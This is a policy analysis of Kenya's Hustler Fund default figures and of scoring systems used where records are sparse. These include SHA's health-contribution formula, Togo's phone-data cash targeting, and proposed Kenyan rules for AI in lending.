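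This is one insider's account, and outsiders cannot check it against the formula because the fund has not published it. The Auditor General's report for the year to June 2023 also suggests loose lending. According to KHRC's summary, the fund had lent without verifying borrowers' identities, lent above its limits and lent again to people who had not repaid. Some of the losses may therefore come from ignoring the rules rather than the scoring formula.

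### Where the 68.3 percent came from

Critics most often quote KHRC's default rate of 68.3 percent. Kajilwa (2025), in *Why civil society wants Hustler Fund scrapped*, dated it to December 2023, and Mwesigwa and colleagues cite it as a rate of non-performing loans, which normally means loans 90 days overdue. Both the date and the description as non-performing loans are probably wrong.

KHRC's main text dates the 68.3 percent default rate to December 2022, when the fund was less than a month old. The first loans fell due on 14 December. Between then and 20 December the repayment rate ranged from 32 to 59 percent and was falling. A default rate of 68.3 percent means borrowers had repaid 31.7 percent, so the figure almost certainly comes from the worst day of that week, when no loan could have been more than six days late. KHRC's summary probably caused the confusion about the date, because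 it gives the amount lent by 19 December 2022 as the total for December 2023.

The figure shows that many people missed their first due date, but not how many never paid. KHRC's estimate that the fund costs taxpayers 71.5 percent of what it lends is also unreliable because it is based on the same figure.

### What the later figures measure

Later figures compare the total the fund has lent since it began with what borrowers still owe. Eastleigh Voice's *State to emulate digital lenders in going after Hustler Fund defaulters* uses figures from Safaricom's annual results. In March 2026 the fund's chief executive, Henry Tanui, gave the latest figures to a parliamentary committee, whose members wanted the defaulters' names, according to The Standard's *MPs demand names of defaulters as Hustler Fund unpaid loans hit Sh12.5b* (2026).

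| Date | Lent since launch (KSh billion) | Unpaid (KSh billion) | Unpaid share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 32.0 | 10.95 | 34 percent | Auditor General, in KHRC |
| March 2024 | 49.5 | 11.4 | 23 percent | Eastleigh Voice |
| March 2026 | 83 | 12.5 | 15 percent | The Standard |

KHRC gives the June 2023 share as 32.4 percent, but its own figures give 34.2 percent, so the digits may be transposed. The Auditor General could not give an opinion on that year's accounts, partly because the fund produced no cashbooks or ledgers, so the first row is the least certain.

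The share could have fallen without the early defaulters paying, because the fund lends the same money again each time a borrower repays, so the total lent grows much faster than the money at risk. Suppose 100 people each borrow KSh 500. Sixty never repay, and the other 40 repay, then borrow and repay 25 more times. The fund has then lent KSh 550,000 and lost KSh 30,000, or about 5 percent, although 60 percent of its borrowers defaulted.

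In June 2023 the fund had 14.2 million loans that were more than 90 days overdue, with an average of KSh 579 outstanding. The average loan during the fund's first three weeks was KSh 578, so most of the bad debt probably comes from people who borrowed once, early on, and never repaid.

Repayment therefore looks much worse when counted by people than by money. At the fund's first anniversary, 19 million people had borrowed and 7.7 million of them, or 41 percent, were active borrowers who had repaid, according to The Standard's *State to reward top Hustler Fund borrowers, increase limit*. The phone company manager's estimate that repayment was "well below 40%" probably also counts people or loans. Mang'eni gave a lower figure, saying that 5 million of the 26 million borrowers, or 19 percent, were paying "really well". The other 81 percent did not all default, since her 5 million would exclude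 someone who repaid once and then stopped borrowing.

In December 2024, Ruto spoke of four million people who had not paid, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Four million Hustler Fund defaulters to unlock higher loans*. That is hard to reconcile with the 14.2 million loans that were overdue eighteen months earlier. Borrowers are unlikely to have cleared most of those loans, because the total unpaid had barely changed.

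The choice of measure also affects comparisons with other government funds. KHRC contrasted its 68.3 percent default rate for the Hustler Fund with rates of 8 percent at the Women Enterprise Fund and 22 percent at the Youth Enterprise Development Fund. The latter two rates measure repayments against lending over five years. By the same method, the Hustler Fund's default rate was about 14 percent in March 2026.

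### Did looser scoring and no listings cause the defaults?

A much larger share of borrowers defaulted on the fund's first loans than the 20 to 30 percent that one bank manager expected among new mass-market customers. The fund had dropped two things that commercial lenders rely on, but the case that this caused the defaults is weaker than it looks, especially for the decision not to list defaulters.

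A KSh 500 loan could not grow past the KSh 1,000 minimum for listing a defaulter, because the interest could not exceed the amount borrowed. A bank making the same loans could not have listed those defaulters either. The president's announcement may still have mattered to people who did not know the rule, but the lack of actual listings can explain only defaults on the larger loans.

People who stayed with the fund also seem to have repaid well without any listings. Between June 2023 and March 2026 the fund lent another KSh 51 billion, while the unpaid total rose by only KSh 1.55 billion, or 3 percent of the new lending. Losses on the new loans were probably higher, because repayments of old debts offset some of the new defaults. If borrowers had repaid KSh 4 billion of the old debt, KSh 5.55 billion of the new loans would be unpaid, or about 11 percent. Even that rate is far below the loss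 rate on the early loans, probably because the first loan worked as a crude credit check and most people who failed it could not borrow again.

The case for scoring is stronger, because a scorecard might have identified some of those people before the fund lent to them. But scoring does not guarantee good repayment on loans this small, as Moonshot found when only about a fifth of its first borrowers repaid.

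Several other features of the fund probably reduced repayment:

- **The political promise.** KHRC found a growing belief that the money was a reward for voting for Ruto. One borrower said of his KSh 500, "I used it for alcohol, and I will not repay." KHRC took such remarks from two news outlets' interviews, which are vivid but not a representative sample. Another person interviewed would not borrow at all, for fear of arrest over KSh 400.
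- **The size and length of the loan.** KSh 475 was too little to stock most stalls, and many people spent it on personal needs. Two weeks is also a short time to earn it back.
- **Weak collection.** A borrower who was a year late on KSh 500 owed less than KSh 50 in interest. After 30 days the fund froze her account, which KHRC says she could get around by moving to another phone company.
- **Who applied.** A loan with no listing and a light penalty is most attractive to people who do not expect to repay, and to those whom other lenders have already refused. Economists call this adverse selection.
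- **The speed of the launch.** The fund lent KSh 9.6 billion in under three weeks, before it had seen how most of its first borrowers behaved.

### What would separate the causes

The fund could use existing data to test whether looser scoring explains its losses. Safaricom should be able to calculate the score each early borrower would have received on a commercial scorecard. Unlike a commercial lender's data, the fund's records probably include millions of people whom such a scorecard would have refused. If 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers repaid, looser scoring would explain much of the loss. If about 40 percent of each group repaid, the cause would lie in the loan or in how people saw the lender.

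A second comparison would use people whose loans from the fund and M-Shwari were due in the same month. If they repaid M-Shwari but not the fund, they could probably afford to pay something, and the difference in repayment would come from how the two lenders priced, collected and presented their loans. Repayment by county could also help test whether borrowers believed the money was a gift, because support for Ruto varied widely between counties. KHRC published county figures for borrowers and lending, but found none for repayment.

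Measuring the effect of reporting defaulters would require an experiment with loans above KSh 1,000. The fund could offer one random group loans with default reporting and another group loans without it. Once people in the first group had accepted, the fund could tell a random half of them that it would not report their defaults after all.

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Reported borrowers against those excused after accepting | The effect of the threat on people who had already chosen to borrow |
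| Excused borrowers against those never threatened | The effect of the threat on who chose to borrow |

About 1,500 borrowers in each of the three groups would usually be enough to detect a rise in repayment from 40 to 45 percent. The fund lends to far more people than that, so the obstacle is willingness rather than cost.

### Reminders, rewards and bigger loans

The fund first responded to defaults by texting borrowers who were more than a year late, telling them to repay or face fines. Olage (2025) reported in *Hustler Fund Struggles as Disbursements Plummet, Defaults Rise* that officials were considering blacklisting by January 2025. Most of the changes since the end of 2024 have instead been rewards. The Bridge Loan gives reliable borrowers 30 days to repay instead of 14 and doubles or triples their limit. Ruto offered the same to defaulters who cleared their debts.

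These rewards have not visibly changed repayment. For every 100 shillings of new lending, the unpaid total grew by about 2.6 shillings between June 2023 and March 2024, before the Bridge Loan existed, and by about 3.3 shillings over the next two years. Both figures come from rounded totals, so the small difference means little.

The fund has also made repayment easier by letting borrowers use Safaricom's loyalty points, which brought in KSh 3 million in the first week (Gakii, 2026, *Borrowers can now repay Hustler Fund loans using bonga points*). At that rate, recovering KSh 12.5 billion would take about 80 years.

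On 24 November 2026 Ruto announced another KSh 5 billion for the fund and higher limits for 4.5 million regular borrowers, with Bridge Loans of up to KSh 150,000, according to allAfrica. The new money comes to about KSh 1,100 per regular borrower, so few of them can borrow near the maximum at once.

Kamau (2026) reported in *Good Hustler Fund Repayers Set for Major Credit Boost Under New Plan* that the government also wants banks to lend to good Hustler Fund borrowers based on their repayment record instead of collateral. If the fund shared only good records, a bank could not tell whether an applicant without one had defaulted or had never borrowed. But the fund has reached so many adults that a bank might reasonably guess default. A list of good borrowers could then work much like the blacklist the president promised to avoid, and it would count against careful people who never wanted the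 loan.

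## What do these findings imply for AI used where records are sparse?

Much of what went wrong in Kenyan digital credit can go wrong wherever a model judges people with few records. A health insurer can misread a blank file as easily as a lender can, and few people in any field will use an appeal that costs more than they stand to gain. But while a lender knows within weeks whether a borrower repaid a month-long loan, an agency that sets insurance premiums or hands out aid may never learn that it misjudged someone.

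Researchers have measured the errors of two systems used where records are sparse: the formula that sets health contributions for Kenya's informal workers, and the model that chose who got emergency cash in rural Togo.

### Kenya's health contributions

The Social Health Authority (SHA), which replaced Kenya's old health insurer in October 2024, charges households 2.75 percent of their income, with a minimum of KSh 300 a month. Employers deduct this from wages. For everyone else, SHA uses a proxy means test, a formula that estimates income from things that are easier to observe. In March 2026, 12.6 million of SHA's 16.8 million principal members worked informally, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026).

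The newsroom Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the formula with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. After an order from the Ombudsman, SHA had released a list of 43 inputs, such as the roof material, the type of toilet and whether the household owns a radio. It also disclosed that the method was two linear regressions, one urban and one rural, fitted to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The formula adds up points much as a credit scorecard does, though Kenyan officials and the press call it AI. SHA kept the weights secret, so the reporters estimated their own from the same survey and tested them on a fifth of the households.

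The rebuilt formula explained 66 percent of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46 percent among rural ones. It overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and got it right for 16 percent. Of the poorest 40 percent of households, it placed 39 percent above that group. Picking households at random would have misplaced 60 percent, so the formula does better than chance. SHA may have made undisclosed corrections, in which case its real error rates will differ.

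A regression like this overestimates the poor even if its builders make no mistakes. On average,

predicted − mean = R² × (actual − mean)

where each term is the logarithm of consumption per person, and R² is the share of variation that the formula explains. Take a rural family that lives on half the typical amount. Its actual gap is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and its predicted gap is 0.46 × −0.69, or −0.32. The formula therefore treats it as living on 73 percent of the typical amount and charges it about 45 percent too much, unless the KSh 300 minimum applies. A family that lives on twice the typical amount pays about 31 percent too little. Cautious lenders likewise move noisy credit scores towards the average, which hurts good borrowers with thin files. Here it hurts the poor, because a household gains by being recognised as below average.

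The formula was most likely to miss poor households that owned something typical of richer ones. Lighthouse Reports describes an elderly farming couple in Murang'a County who sometimes skip meals. They have a covered toilet and a radio, and the husband once completed a year of vocational school. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

The designers knew that errors would fall on the poor. The government gave priority to assessing rich households correctly. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, explained in The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) that a rich household that pays too little will never report the mistake, whereas a poor household that pays too much can appeal. Shortly before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned SHA that the survey was out of date and included few households from the poorest areas. It recommended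 adjustments and a way for people to contest their assessments, but said it could not give accuracy figures for the adjusted model. When Lighthouse Reports tested the adjustments, the share of low-income households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 percent.

Khaoya's argument depends on appeals that work. *Jua Kali Kenyans paying Sh600 to SHA* (Muchangi, 2025) reported in January 2025 that SHA typically did not consider appeals against contributions below KSh 1,000. SHA's own figures, published in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026), put 92 percent of informal households at KSh 850 or less. If SHA still applied that threshold, more than nine in ten of these households had no appeal, including nearly all the poor ones that the design relied on to complain. A household billed KSh 650 when it should pay KSh 300 would be among them.

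Members can now appeal by dialling a short code on any phone, according to K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone*. This is much easier than visiting an office, but it is of little use unless someone reviews the appeal. Florence Atieno, who had struggled to pay while pregnant, used the automated appeal and got a refusal with no reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

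In May 2026 SHA defended the formula by pointing out that the old insurer's flat fee of KSh 500 took 5 percent of an income of KSh 10,000 (People Daily, *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé*, 2026). A household with that income would now pay KSh 300 if assessed correctly, so the reform helps poor families whom the formula identifies as poor. But households pay more than the old fee if SHA estimates their income above about KSh 18,200, and SHA's figures show that this applies to more than half of informal households. SHA offered the same figures as evidence that the formula favours the poor, but they cannot show whether the charges match people's incomes.

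SHA also promised simpler appeals and shorter reviews, according to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Deputy President Kithure Kindiki has promised a review of the tool itself, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry*.

### Phone records and cash aid in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census held no information on poverty. To extend the programme to rural areas, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers, who published their evaluation as *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

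The researchers used satellite-based estimates of wealth to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. They then used a model to rank phone users within those cantons, based on phone companies' records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which mast, along with mobile data and mobile-money use. To learn which patterns in these records indicate poverty, they surveyed 8,915 phone users just before the expansion. The model scored 5.7 million people, and 57,000 new recipients had priority for payment between November 2020 and March 2021, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021).

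The programme could afford to pay 29 percent of people in the chosen cantons. The phone model missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent. The government's other options were to pay everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger districts, or everyone in the poorest cantons, and these would have missed 61 and 67 percent respectively. Choosing people at random would have missed about 70 percent. These figures use a proxy means test to identify the poor, because a phone interview was too short to ask about every purchase, and that test explained only 48 percent of the variation in consumption. In a simulated national programme, where a long field survey had recorded consumption, the phone model missed 50 percent of the poor and a newly built proxy means test missed 37 percent. Phone data was therefore a good substitute where no household register existed, but a worse choice than an existing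 register.

Most of those who missed out never reached the model. About 40 percent of eligible voters tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded. If the poorest got through these steps as often as other people did, this is what happened to every 100 of them:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Poorest voters in the chosen cantons | 100 |
| Tried to register | 40 |
| Registered successfully | 29 |
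| Selected by the model | 14 |

The model excluded 15 of the 86 people who got nothing. The other 71 had no phone, did not hear of the programme, did not try, or failed to complete the menu, which took four attempts on average. The real number for the poorest was probably lower than 14, since they are less likely to own a phone. Only 33 percent of rural women owned one, compared with 71 percent of rural men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. An audit of the model alone would therefore have missed the largest disadvantage women faced.

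A refused applicant could show that her voter card gave the wrong district, but she had little basis for contesting the model's decision, because it was a complicated function of how she used her phone. The error rates are public because the researchers interviewed people whether or not the programme would pay them.

### What a lender finds out and an agency does not

| | Kenyan digital lender | Kenya's SHA | Togo's Novissi |
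|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Repayment | Household income | Household consumption |
| Learns from | Its own past borrowers | A 2021 survey | Surveys of phone owners |
| Knows least about | People it refused | Families in the poorest areas | People without phones |
| Finds an error through | A missed due date | An appeal or a new survey | A new survey |

A good survey includes people whatever the agency later decides about them, so it avoids the gap in a lender's data left by people the lender refused. But survey data goes out of date. In Togo, using a model or phone data that was 18 months out of date cut precision by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over choosing people by district. SHA's survey was about three years old when its formula went into use, and food prices and earnings had changed a great deal by then.

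Mistakes also affect the two kinds of organisation differently. A lender that misjudges a borrower loses its own money, but an aid agency that wrongly refuses a poor family spends no more and gets no sign of its mistake. For SHA, an overcharge looks like extra revenue until the household stops paying. One engineer who worked on the formula told The Elephant's reporters that the government had asked whether the formula could produce a higher yield.

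SHA cannot use non-payment to check whether its income estimates are right. Africa Check reports 4.78 million active contributors. If employers were paying for all 4.2 million salaried members, fewer than 600,000 informal members, or about 5 percent, were paying as well. SHA cannot tell how many of the others were billed too much, because most informal members also fell behind on the old insurer's flat fee, and a healthy family may decide to wait before paying. Loans also go unpaid for many reasons, but a lender can check its predictions because it observes repayment, whereas SHA never observes the income it estimates.

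For the same reason, the lenders' method of testing people with a tiny first loan does not work for aid. An agency could give a stranger a small payment, but nothing she did next would reveal whether she had needed it.

### Practices worth adopting, and their costs

The easiest change is to store a missing record as missing rather than clean, and the default rates of Kenya's unscored borrowers support it. In Togo, 27 percent of registrations in late 2020 matched no phone history, often because the SIM was new, and the programme scored only people with a history. An agency needs a rule for such people before it launches. Recording missing data separately takes some programming and enough known outcomes to judge the people without records. About 200 loans to people with empty files would measure a default rate of 11.5 percent to within four or five percentage points.

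A lender should also keep approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, since no other data shows how they would repay. If it makes 2,000 such loans of KSh 1,000 and 40 percent default without paying anything, it loses KSh 800,000. Fees of 7.5 percent from the other 1,200 borrowers reduce the loss to KSh 710,000. That is about 0.1 percent of the KSh 650 million that the average licensed digital lender had on loan in August 2026, but 3.6 percent for a lender with KSh 20 million. The estimated default rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Defaulting also harms the 800 borrowers, so the lender should keep the loans small. The evidence for this practice is strong, because M-Shwari's bank found another million customers through a similar experiment.

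For an aid agency or insurer, the equivalent is to visit a random sample of the people it refused or charged, and count the mistakes. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which modelled a cash programme in Ethiopia, puts the cost of collecting a short scorecard at about 13 dollars per household at local purchasing power, against transfers of 100 dollars. A sample of 2,000 households would then cost about 26,000 dollars, or 260 transfers. Interviews that record everything a family consumes take hours and would cost several times more. Without such a sample, nobody can say how often the agency is wrong, and that was IDinsight's position days before SHA's launch.

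Penalties should be proportionate to the amount owed. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each borrow KSh 500, suppose the threat of a listing leads five more to repay. The lender gains KSh 2,500. If 20 others default and each later needs a clearance certificate at its 2019 price of about KSh 2,200, borrowers lose KSh 44,000. Kenya's KSh 1,000 floor for listings reduces lenders' leverage on the smallest loans, but in this example their loss is much smaller than what borrowers would pay for certificates. No study has measured how much the threat raises repayment on loans this small.

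Health insurance can break the same rule more severely. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, broke her leg before she had joined SHA. The formula set her contribution at KSh 650 a month, and she had to pay for a full year, KSh 7,800, before surgery. Her friends raised less than half, and the hospital sent her home for a week, The Elephant reported. SHA now offers informal workers an instalment plan, so they need less money upfront.

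Agencies that share records should report good outcomes as well as bad, because a file with only one kind misleads readers. This takes almost no extra technical work for a lender that already sends files to a bureau, but reporting good outcomes helps its rivals, so a regulator has to require it. The case for this practice rests mostly on arithmetic and on the implausible records that some Kenyan lenders submitted, not on a measured gain to borrowers.

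People also need to be warned before they are harmed, somewhere they will see the warning. A warning about a fraudulent loan usually goes to the fraudster's phone. The phone company could instead text every line registered under the borrower's identity number, which M-Shwari already uses to trace debts. At about a shilling per message, this would cost less than a call from a debt collector. It would help only if the phone company agreed to match lines for other lenders, and it would not reach someone with no line of her own. In health insurance, people need to be told their contribution and how to challenge it before they are ill, whereas Nduta learned hers in hospital.

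The most expensive practice is letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can change the result. Even a short review of a KSh 300 loan costs the lender far more than the loan's fee. Appeals are much more affordable for SHA, because its mistakes are larger and recur. A household charged KSh 650 a month instead of KSh 300 overpays by KSh 4,200 a year. If a tenth of SHA's informal members appealed and each case took an hour, the reviews would cost about KSh 441 million at the KSh 350 an hour assumed earlier, or 0.3 percent of the KSh 148 billion that SHA expected to collect in a year. Kenya's 100,000 community health promoters could perhaps do the reviews through home visits.

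South Africa's experience suggests what happens without a human reviewer. In the opinion article *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that automated checks wrongly exclude poor people from a monthly grant because no human looks at how informal workers live. A High Court judge also found the grant's regulations unconstitutional, as MyPressportal's *Supreme Court of Appeal hears challenge over Sassa’s R370 monthly grant* (2026) reported. The state appealed, and the appeal court reserved its judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*.

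### Can newer AI make up for thin records?

Newer AI can make better use of existing records and may help people create new ones, but it cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

The most obvious use for a language model is reading transaction messages. It could sort payments into categories without the hand-labelling and hand-written rules that lenders have relied on, and it could handle new wording and Swahili. Small lenders would save money and have fewer errors in their data. But Achieng, who is paid in cash, would still have messages from only four days a month.

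The hypothetical lender that sorted 10,000 borrowers into three ranges by days of M-Pesa use illustrates this limit. Its score had a Gini of 0.25. No ranking can beat one that orders people by their true default rate given what the lender knows, and the three ranges were already in that order. So if the lender knows only each borrower's range, no model, however powerful, can have a Gini above 0.25. To do better, the lender needs other information about its borrowers.

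Stronger models help when a lender holds many facts about each person. Some recent models train on many tables, often artificial ones, and learn general patterns that they can apply to a new table with few rows. These could suit a new lender that has seen only 300 defaults. So far, tests of more flexible methods on thin-record data have found small gains. In Kanziga and colleagues' East African test of who had a bank account, a standard machine-learning method reached a Gini of 0.75 and a plain regression reached 0.71. Gains in choosing whom to aid are also often modest and vary between settings, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025).

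Small gains can still matter to borrowers. The difference between 0.71 and 0.75 is about two points of AUC. Kanziga and colleagues cite an older comparison of 41 methods on credit data in which the best gained three to five points. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, suppose a lender wants to cut its default rate from 20 percent to 10 percent.

| Gini of the score | Applicants approved | Would-be repayers refused |
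|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.33 | 28 percent | 68 percent |
| 0.40 | 42 percent | 52 percent |

A five-point gain in AUC, which would raise the Gini from 0.30 to 0.40, would nearly double the number of people the lender could approve. The lender would still refuse half of those who would have repaid.

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, February 2026) gives a better idea of what can be predicted about people from their phone records. It matched surveys to phone records in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, gave three kinds of model about 2,000 features for each person, and kept the best model. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

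| What the model predicted | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Household assets | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Phone records predicted what people owned fairly well but barely predicted what they earned. Surveys measure informal incomes badly, which may explain part of this result, and a future model might do somewhat better. But the same records and methods worked well for assets, so the records probably lack information about income. In Kenya, a draft framework would make lenders check whether borrowers can afford a loan. A lender that estimated income from call records to meet this rule would be close to guessing. M-Pesa messages should work better because they list actual payments, though not cash ones.

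Accuracy rose quickly until the models had learned from surveys of 1,000 to 2,000 people, and more slowly after that. Models that covered only towns or only the countryside did worse than national ones, because part of the national models' accuracy came from telling urban and rural people apart. A lender or agency that serves one poor district should therefore expect lower accuracy than in a national test.

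Organisations with no local records can start with another country's data. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study by Speakman and others, who launched a phone-based loan in an East African country that had no suitable repayment data by using data from a neighbour with an established market. M-Shwari's bank similarly used repayments of airtime advances. A model built on borrowed data is a reasonable first guess for a lender, which will soon have its own repayment data to replace it. It is riskier for an aid agency. In Togo, accuracy fell within 18 months even though the model stayed in the same country. It could fall further when a model is moved to another country, and an agency that never surveys its own applicants would not notice.

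Language models could do more by collecting new information than by reading old data. A model could interview Achieng about her stall by phone, or read photographs of her sales notebook, for far less than a loan officer would cost. But she would have a reason to exaggerate, and other applicants could use the same tools to produce a convincing notebook for a stall that does not exist. A lender could test whether such evidence predicts repayment by collecting it from all applicants and approving some of them at random. An aid agency, which has no repayments to check against, would have to visit some of the stalls.

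A stronger model cannot determine how refused applicants would have repaid, whether a loan under Achieng's identity number was hers, or who is missing from the data. Finding out requires lending to such applicants, asking Achieng, and visiting people the data may have missed. Aiken and colleagues limit their 2026 results to phone users, and *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a study of aid in rural Afghanistan also had people missing from its data.

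### The case for more data, and Kenya's rules

Lenders respond to sparse records by collecting and sharing more data. Mwesigwa and colleagues found that Kenyan phone companies, banks and startups responded to high default rates with more scoring and new sources of data. Kevin Mutiso of the lenders' association argued in allAfrica in September 2026 that scoring data should move with the customer because a repayment history belongs to the borrower who earned it.

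He has a good point. If Achieng could take a record of eleven repaid loans to a rival lender, she could bargain for a better price, and Safaricom would lose some of its market power. His members would gain too, since most of them lack Safaricom's data. The proposal does less for people who have no record to move. It could make things worse for them, because once most applicants share their data, lenders may assume that anyone who doesn't is hiding something. In a Rwandan study, scores based on airtime purchases alone worked about as well as scores based on much fuller records, which gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence that each extra kind of data improves decisions.

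Mutiso wants AI rules that would make the Central Bank the lead regulator for AI in finance and require every lender to keep a register of its models, with a named person responsible for each. These ideas borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Two Kenyan drafts already cover automated lending, whatever method the lender uses. The Central Bank's proposed rules for non-bank lenders would require reasons for a refusal, and the draft consumer protection framework includes affordability checks.

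His most contentious proposal, lighter duties for simple scorecards than for opaque systems, would spare small lenders much paperwork. But SHA's formula is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and a version of it overestimated four in five of the poorest households. The reporters could discover this because the method was simple and SHA had been made to disclose it. A rule based on opacity would have put the formula in the lighter tier, although the formula sets the price of health care for millions of people. Regulators would do better to start with how many people a system is used to assess and how much a mistake harms them, and to relax only the explanation duties for simple systems. Central Bank rules would also not cover SHA, because it is not a lender.
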